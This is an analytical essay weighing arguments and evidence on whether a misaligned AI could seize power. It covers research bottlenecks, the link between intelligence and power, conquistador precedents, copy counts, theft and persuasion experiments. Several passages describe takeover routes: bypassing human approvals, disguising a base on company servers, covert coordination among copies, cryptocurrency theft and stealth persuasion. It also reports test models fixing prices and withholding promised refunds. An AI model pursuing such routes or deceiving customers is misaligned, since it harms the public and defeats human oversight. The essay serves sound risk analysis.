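Amodei thinks a lack of ideas limits much of biology more than a lack of experiments does. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, leads to more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes in small projects that others thought unpromising. He takes this as a sign that the discoveries depend on skill, and expects AI to make them at least ten times faster.

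His main example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. But some of that delay came from the need for experiments. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007. A cleverer biologist might have thought of that experiment sooner, but would still have had to run it.

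*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if thinking is abundant and laboratories are scarce, it makes sense for AI systems to do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments and analyse the results. They could also re-examine old data or run simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. But Google DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 structures that people had measured over the previous half-century. Few other fields have data of that quality.

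Automated laboratories can shorten the work surrounding an experiment. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days in search of mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It found some that were six times as active as those it started with. The robot saved time by working almost around the clock and choosing its next experiments automatically, but it did not speed up the chemical reactions.

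Checking experimental results can become the slow step. In 2023, the developers of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the laboratory had misidentified most of them and scientists already knew the rest. An AI system that runs experiments faster than it can reliably interpret them may accumulate mistakes.

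Testing can become a bottleneck when AI makes the earlier stages of research easier. If a laboratory comes up with three times as many hypotheses but can test no more than before, the extra ones are left in a backlog. The laboratory still benefits from being able to test the most promising third, but its finished results are unlikely to triple.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug. The candidate then had to go through clinical trials, and Amodei notes that experiments on people often take years. Much of that time is spent making sure the drug is safe and effective, so trial times are weak evidence of how long a hostile system would need to develop something harmful.

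### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, even after allowing for physical limits. They start from a standard economic formula:

*growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4*

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The 0.75 is their value for the parallelization exponent, and the −2.4 reflects how new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, as it roughly has, the formula has technology growing by 1.25 percent a year. To sustain ten times that rate, research effort would have to jump about 22-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, making it about 620 times larger after a decade.

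MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, so they require a 10,000-fold increase. They then estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the decade after AI systems match human researchers. Their conservative estimate is ten million-fold in a table and ten billion-fold in the text. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the increase they require.

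A second formula accounts for physical limits by setting research effort equal to *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *P* stays fixed, *C* has to grow about 7,400-fold over the decade to produce the century of progress, which is within the allowed 10,000-fold increase.

This formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Under this formula, a million times as much thinking in the same laboratories would at first make technology advance about 1,400 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends 40 percent of its time waiting can never go more than 2.5 times faster. The truth probably lies between these two models, since researchers can replace some experiments with thought but not all of them.

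MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable formula in a footnote, crediting Phil Trammell. If progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to 19.6 percent a year, compared with the roughly 15 percent needed for a century of progress in a decade. They admit that the case is then no longer clear, especially because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

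MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument doesn't depend on every field advancing. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply the century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But for a hostile system, it matters which fields advance, because progress in pure mathematics won't supply a missing material or machine. The estimate also covers AI research worldwide, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that progress might lag a few years behind the growth in research effort. If a hostile system had to win within six months, research at ten times the normal pace would produce about five years' worth of progress in that time, and some of it would go to the system's opponents.

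### The dispute over molecular machines

Tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule have featured in takeover scenarios for decades, including the one Kelly rejected. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such machines in the 1980s and published detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). In theory, the machines could make almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that Eric Drexler's proposed molecular assemblers could not work. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he wrote that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, but that the fingers would not fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as ribosomes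 in living cells do when they build proteins. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that biological machinery needs water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler maintained that his designs would need neither water nor enzymes.

Two experts who accepted the same laws of physics had thought about the problem for years and still disagreed. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council examined Drexler's proposals, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such machines might become, and recommended experiments to find out. A faster thinker could simulate many more of the reactions and might discover a decisive flaw or a much better design. It would still need to build early versions with tools that don't yet exist and see how they failed.

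MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late in a period of rapid technological progress. For an AI system to invent molecular machines within days, Drexler would have to be right about such machines, and the system would have to get from theory to a working factory with almost no trial and error. Neither is impossible, but there is little evidence for the second.

### Plans that need few new experiments

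A hostile system may not need new physical technology. Luuk accepts that the argument about experiments loses its force if existing knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe. The threat then depends on whether the system can gain control of equipment, institutions or people. It may not need great intelligence either. In the first simulated setting, where most of the knowledge was already available and there were no useless hypotheses, an agent that chose almost entirely at random finished in 23 units of time, compared with 12 for the superintelligent agent.

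Luuk also treats purely digital plans as an exception, because a program can test many ideas quickly and in parallel. Approval delays still slowed the superintelligent agent nearly fivefold in the digital setting, compared with 1.6-fold for the regular agent, because the superintelligent agent had wasted so little time before the delays were added. The result assumes that the agent can't get around the approvals, which a capable hacker might be able to do.

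Digital work also involves waiting. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems doing AI research would have to wait for larger and larger training experiments, and that they can't speed up the manufacture of better chips at will. Cyberattacks need less equipment. If a system has a copy of the target software, it can try millions of approaches in private. It can't practise this way on a bank's employees or a network's defenders, and each failed attempt on the real target gives them a chance to notice.

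## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A system that already knows how to do great harm still has to get hold of equipment, money or people. Many writers on AI risk expect a much more intelligent system to manage this, because people gained power over other animals. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people. People still keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and have brought them close to extinction. Alexander thinks intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. Lions can't understand or respond to what people do, and he worries that people would be just as helpless against a superintelligence.

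Alexander accepts that one person among a pack of lions, with nothing to make weapons from, would soon be dead, but he thinks a superintelligence would be better placed because it would start out with all of human civilisation to manipulate. He gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, who posted a design on an internet forum, kept a store of the currency and became a multibillionaire. But Nakamoto's fortune depended on millions of strangers deciding that Bitcoin was worth something, and most people who launched digital currencies later had no such success.

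### Brains or culture

Individual intelligence may not be what made people so powerful. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice most of the day, but Bob can buy drinks from other continents at the nearest shop. Bob benefits from discoveries that people have shared and accumulated over generations, and from banks and communications that let him deal with strangers anywhere. Grace adds that elephants don't rule gnats, and that species of every level of intelligence live side by side.

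The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but the explorers didn't know how to prepare it. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, which probably contributed to the deaths of Burke and Wills. The Yandruwandha had inherited a method that made it safe, although nobody at the time could have explained the chemistry. Only John King survived from the group, by living with the Yandruwandha.

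If Henrich is right, the comparison with lions is misleading, but that doesn't necessarily help people. A language model has learned from most of what people have written down, so its knowledge is much closer to Bob's than to Alice's. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from this writing and at coordinating. They may lack what people learn by copying one another, or the knowledge built into a factory's machines, which even the factory's owner may never have seen in writing.

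The objection is much stronger against a single system that is only somewhat cleverer than people. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace thinks that expecting a slightly superhuman mind to produce better weapons than a whole society is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. The objection largely doesn't apply to Amodei's country of 50 million copies, because it is the size of a society.

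Bob's power also depends on his place in society, such as whether he has a job, a vote and a bank account, and whether anyone listens to him. An AI system has none of these by right, and its owner usually keeps whatever it earns. Grace therefore doubts that systems of roughly human ability would gain power quickly. A hostile system would have to steal what it needed, obtain it by deception or find people willing to act for it.

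### Three conquests

In the early 16th century, several small groups of Europeans gained power over societies in which they were outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, describes three of these groups in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). He argues that a small AI system might likewise take over the world without a godlike advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés, he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520 and killed many of his men. He came back the next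 year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, and captured the city.

**Francisco Pizarro** reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He persuaded the emperor to meet him, ambushed his retinue, took him hostage and gave orders through him. The Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions and fought one another. They gained complete control only in 1572.

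Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannon.

Kokotajlo thinks technology was important in all three cases but far from overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo attributes the rest of their success to better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests.

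In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process. People obey whoever they expect others to obey, and each victory brings the conqueror new allies for the next battle. On this account, a system could start out weaker than its combined opponents and grow by defeating some and recruiting others. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage might suggest that it would need to be stronger than all of them together from the start. A participant in the discussion after the talk compared this process to an epidemic, saying that once the conqueror's advantage passes a certain threshold, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer.

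### Disease and allies

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease, rather than technology or strategy, had defeated the American empires. By some estimates, smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Africa killed as many as 90 to 95 percent of the native population. Africans had more immunity to these diseases, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century. According to AI Impacts, Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

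He had some reason to withdraw it. Afonso succeeded without a plague. Even if 90 percent of the Aztecs had died before the fighting, several hundred thousand would still have faced Cortés's original force of 500. In fact, most of the deaths came in the decades after the conquest, and smallpox also killed Cortés's allies.

But Afonso captured ports, not empires, and had better ships and more support from home. Both times a few hundred men brought down an empire, there was an epidemic. In Peru, it killed the emperor and his heir, and Pizarro arrived during the civil war that followed. In Mexico, the inhabitants of Tenochtitlan expelled Cortés before smallpox reached the city, and he took it only after the outbreak. Disease probably helped him more by killing leaders and disrupting the chain of command than by reducing the number of defenders. Kokotajlo's limit therefore still seems sensible: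 a small force has its best chance when its opponents are already in disorder.

Local allies were at least as important. They made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army, according to Kokotajlo, and many came from Tlaxcala, a city with its own quarrel with the Aztecs. The Spaniards also kept most local rulers and the existing tribute system, because they didn't speak the languages and couldn't have governed otherwise. An AI system might likewise leave existing institutions in place, but it would first need allies who thought they had something to gain. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge.

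The conquests are better evidence about what small forces can do than about what intelligence can do. The Spaniards need not have been cleverer than the Aztecs or the Incas, and Pizarro couldn't read. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence could give an AI system the advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. That is plausible for skills a system can practise in private, but the conquistadors had learned from real conquests, beginning with the Canary Islands. Looking only at the winners could also mislead. Kokotajlo estimates that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and says that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Those failures didn't stop later expeditions, but a failed attempt by an AI system might put everyone on guard.

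### Clever people rarely rule

If intelligence reliably brought power, the cleverest people would probably run most countries and companies. Grace points out that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average.

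Large reviews of the research have found only modest correlations between intelligence and success. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) found a correlation of about 0.2 with income, and *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) found a similar one, 0.27, with leadership after statistical corrections. A correlation of 0.2 means that intelligence accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in income. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would on average be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in income, ahead of about two-thirds of people.

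The heads of large companies aren't exceptionally intelligent either. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used scores from the compulsory military assessments of more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17 percent, but hardly any of the men who scored that high run large companies.

This pattern may be quite different for an AI system far more intelligent than any human, because nobody has data anywhere near that range. If the pattern did hold, the system would look almost harmless. At ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, it would be only two above the average in income, a level that about one person in 44 already exceeds. Similarly, if every car in a race has between 100 and 110 horsepower, the best driver will usually win, but a car with 1,000 horsepower would still have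 a large advantage.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that people with high IQs don't run the world, but locates the danger in a mind that differs from ours in kind. Many very clever people would also rather study mathematics than run a government, so a low correlation between intelligence and power partly reflects their choices. A misaligned system that sought power would not share this preference, and it could divide the work among many copies of itself.

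The weight of the human evidence depends on how narrow the range of human intelligence is. Alexander argues that it is tiny. Evolution took about five million years to get from chimpanzees to people, with only minor changes to the brain, while the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within a species. Grace doubts this because the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Computers also took about four decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997. But chess is an imperfect measure of the range because champions have trained for many years and most other players haven't.

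### Room for improvement

Some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always leads to a draw. Grace's other example is that if existing forks are already 95 percent as good as a fork can be, a brilliant designer can't make one twice as good. Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather also leave little room for improvement.

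Grace expects much more room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so calculators were predictably going to beat them at arithmetic. She suspects that people also often reason with mental abilities meant for something else, as she does when she uses her intuitions about water to think about economics. She also expects a lot of room for improvement in tasks where thinking time is the main delay.

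Contests are a special case because the result depends on relative ability. A slightly better lawyer may win a case that a slightly worse one would lose, so extra ability stays valuable at any level. But if both sides hire equally good AI lawyers, their chances of winning may be the same as before. Taking control from people is a contest of this kind. The system wouldn't have to be close to perfect, but it would have to be better than whatever its opponents were using at the time.

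A misaligned AI's opponents would have AI tools of their own. Grace notes that an AI agent that makes art would have seemed astonishingly fast in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the art software of late 2022. An agent has an advantage when events move quickly, because it doesn't have to consult a tool. This matters little for a large, slow decision, just as someone buying a house gains nothing by doing the sums in their head instead of on a calculator. All this assumes that people can trust their tools. If the tools were copies of the hostile system, they would do their users more harm than good.

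### Power instead of intelligence

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than on intelligence. People have become far more powerful through their tools, including computers, without any comparable change in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual.

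Narayanan and Kapoor describe many steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Someone has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, identifies this as the central disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence assume that capability leads to power, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions, incentives and regulation for safety.

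The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which both Alexander and Kokotajlo belong, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which first defends the idea of superintelligence against the charge that intelligence is too vague to compare. It cites a parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person, since "larger" could refer to height, weight or volume. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness but not to the point about power, because something can clearly exceed a person in size or intelligence and still depend on others, as a jumbo jet depends on fuel, a runway and permission to land.

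The group's evidence about adoption is more relevant to power. Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals, courts and insurers mostly use decades-old statistical methods for important predictions. They have good reason to, since one complex tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users, who don't wait for institutions, determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. A doctor can still ignore the advice, so the AI has influence but not control. But this evidence suggests that an AI system may not have to force its way into important decisions, because people will consult it anyway.

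Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in both tasks, and that chance accounts for most of the remaining error. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie exactly at the level of today's best people. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits, but teams of talented amateurs with simple software have since overtaken them.

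In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought human ability was fixed. People forecast better with better data and tools, and AI can be one of those tools. They don't think forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later response to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because changing people's opinions isn't the same as getting them to act against their own interests.

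*AI is Not Normal Technology* also observes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of how people will stay in charge to superintelligent AI, a concept they find incoherent as usually described. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that people deploy and supervise in the ordinary way. It still shows that a hostile, broadly expert AI would be harmless without access. But access depends partly on ability, because a more capable system can be better at getting past external barriers.

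### Chess with missing pieces

Chess makes it possible to measure how far ability can make up for a lack of resources. When both sides start with a full set of pieces, people have no chance. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the leading chess program, Stockfish, a rating of 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. A player whose opponent has a rating *D* points higher can expect to score

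*1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))*

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a difference of 706 points, Carlsen would score about 0.017 per game, or less than two points in a hundred games. This is only a rough figure, because programs and people rarely play each other and so earn their ratings separately.

At the other extreme, no amount of skill is enough. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Even an opponent with little practice could win by trading piece for piece.

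Chess matches played with a handicap give a rough idea of how large an advantage a weaker player needs to beat a stronger one. In 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020, it played six games against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and started each one without a knight. Smerdon won the match 5–1. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point, a knight is worth three of the 39 points each side starts with, so a grandmaster could beat a far stronger program that had given up about 8 percent of its material.

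That figure depends on the program and its opponent. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for games with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. A program that has learned to avoid exchanges and make the position confusing can overcome a larger handicap, especially when its opponent is weaker or has little time to think.

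These games show that the best human play is far below the best possible play, and that greater ability can compensate for fewer resources, but only up to a point. They can't show where that point lies in politics or war. A chess program has practised on millions of games with the same rules, both players can see the whole board, and nobody can switch the program off when it starts winning. An AI attempting a takeover would lack these advantages, which would make its task harder than chess.

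Other differences between chess and real conflict would favor the AI. Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent gets no extra moves, but in a real conflict it might get many more. A chess player knows that a game is in progress, whereas people might not notice a hostile system until it was well ahead. Captured chess pieces leave the board, while defeated opponents in politics often change sides. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can use the pieces they capture, would be a better model of Cortés's campaign.

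### Where ability counts most

Ability seems to matter most where attempts take little effort or money, feedback is quick and one success is enough, as in finding a flaw in a program and in much of mathematics and engineering design. It also matters a lot in fast contests between opponents with similar resources, where a small advantage can decide the outcome again and again.

Intelligence counts for less where the outcome depends on how much each side has. Better planning can't replace the ammunition an army lacks or run a chip factory without electricity. Trust is also a resource, since commanders, ministers and bankers have authority because other people accept it, and that acceptance usually takes years to earn. An AI system could gain some of it by impersonating someone or advising a person who already has it, but others can withdraw it once they find out. Luck matters most in elections,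 wars and other events that nobody can forecast well, though a system that can survive failure and try again depends on it less.

Taking control would involve all of these. A system that is far more able than people but has nothing else is like the chess program with only its king and pawns, unless it can use its ability to get what it lacks. It would have to start with what it could get from inside a computer, such as money, passwords and help from people who don't know what they are helping.

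## How could software gain money, influence and control over people?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, provided there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed a system that can do whatever a remote worker can do, rather than Bostrom's superintelligence, which invents new weapons and outwits everyone. He then asked how many copies its makers could run. He compared these copies to a fast-growing population, about as large as ours, of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. In his view, anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about AI systems without bodies.

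### Counting the copies

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and Karnofsky's estimate depends on this difference. Using research by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained the system could run it for a total of 10^16 seconds (10^30 / 10^14), or 317 million years. Its makers could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, until there were billions of them.

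His running costs look about right. In Erdil's example of eight chips serving 58 conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, each conversation costs about 28 cents an hour and uses 5 × 10^13 operations a second. Llama is far from human-level, but GPT-6 Astra solved its physics problems for under $3 each. If such a problem takes an expert an eight-hour day, that is less than 40 cents per hour of expert work. These low costs may not generalise, since in Ord's figures some models cost more than $100 an hour on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

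Karnofsky's figure for training compute is far above current practice. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 2,000 times fewer than he assumed. The table combines that estimate with the compute needed to run Llama.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Grok 4's training, Llama's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
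| Operations per second for each copy | 10^14 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Copies for one year | 317 million | about 320,000 |
| Chip rental per copy per hour | $0.20 | $0.28 |
| Chip rental for all copies for the year | $560 billion | $0.8 billion |

On these figures, the number of copies would be closer to the staff of one very large company than to the workforce of a continent. But a company can run a model on more chips than it used to train it. A million H100s could run about 7 million copies of this size, which is consistent with Amodei's "millions". Each copy would also write about 20 times faster than a person speaks, an advantage that Karnofsky doesn't use in his argument.

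The number of copies may not grow as fast as training budgets. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token in the training text, while writing a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model could therefore write about three times as many tokens as the model learned from. A larger model needs proportionally more computation for both training and writing, so only training on more tokens allows more copies, and the supply of human text is finite. This limit has loosened since 2022, because companies now also train models by having them practise on problems, which uses a lot of computation without needing more text.

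### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate, perhaps simply by opening email accounts and writing to each other. Critics replied that an overseer could read the emails, or pose as a fellow conspirator. Anything that lets two AI systems verify each other's goals would probably also help people verify them, and companies will use AI to watch their AI. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take such good oversight for granted. The critics' objection is much stronger for systems from rival companies than for copies of one model, which may share the same goals from the start.

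Misaligned systems would also have trouble choosing when to act. Karnofsky compares them to a population that avoids doomed, isolated revolts and waits until it can win. But while one system waits, people go on building others, which may have different goals and become its rivals. If it acts early to prevent this, it reveals that it is misaligned.

Other critics doubt that anyone could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new researchers within a year, since most inventions still need prototypes, trials and customers. They also expect governments to take control of such a valuable technology before it reaches that scale. Government control could make a takeover harder, because fewer copies would be in private hands, or easier, because a guarded military site with its own power supply would be an excellent base for a hostile system.

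Karnofsky thinks the systems would most need a base, because people could otherwise shut down the servers. Human allies might rent property for them, or the systems might make a company's own servers appear to be doing their normal work. Either plan requires money, helpers, access to computers or authority.

### Earning money

A population of copies can pay for its own growth only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. At 28 cents an hour, a copy costs about $6.70 a day. A competent remote worker could easily earn more than that, but the first AI system to run a real shop didn't.

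In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money overall. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools rarely had a loss-making week, although employees could still talk them into bad deals.

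Researchers can repeat a test more often when the business is simulated. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who played once ended with $844. In its worst run, the model ended with less than $500. Models often failed because they never recovered from a small mistake, such as misreading a delivery date. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was making about $8,000 in a harder version that lasted a simulated year. Andon Labs reported that the model fixed prices with competitors and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay.

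Both kinds of test involve small sums, and a hostile system wouldn't choose a snack business to make money. It could look for programming work or trade on financial markets, as Karnofsky suggests, though as a trader it would compete with firms that already use fast computers and AI. The tests are more informative about reliability, because running a business requires avoiding ruinous mistakes for months, which the early models could not do.

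### Stealing money

Theft can succeed after many failures, so it suits current systems better. In December 2025, Anthropic published a test in which AI agents attacked simulated copies of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents found ways to take $4.6 million from contracts that criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended. They then searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws worth $3,694. GPT-5's search alone cost $3,476.

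That is hardly a profit, but costs have been falling quickly and a single large theft could change the result. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. At 28 cents an hour each, that would pay to run about 600,000 copies for a year. A thief would have trouble spending it all, because anyone can trace the transfers, and exchanges can freeze the funds. Still, the Bybit theft shows that attackers working remotely can obtain money on the scale a hostile system would need.

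### Persuasion in the laboratory

The best evidence that AI can influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

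| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The last row is particularly relevant to a fast AI system. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

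AI seems to persuade people about as well with deception as with honesty. In a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and shifted belief substantially in both directions. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. A hostile system would have no reason to limit itself to accurate information or to refuse.

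Talking to an AI also led people to give more money to charity. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence. The donations were real, but giving pennies to a well-known charity is a much smaller act than betraying an employer.

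The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment to persuade. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone)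 whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 changed by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and about 21 points with the open conversation.

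Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But a passing remark is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people the covert arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded.

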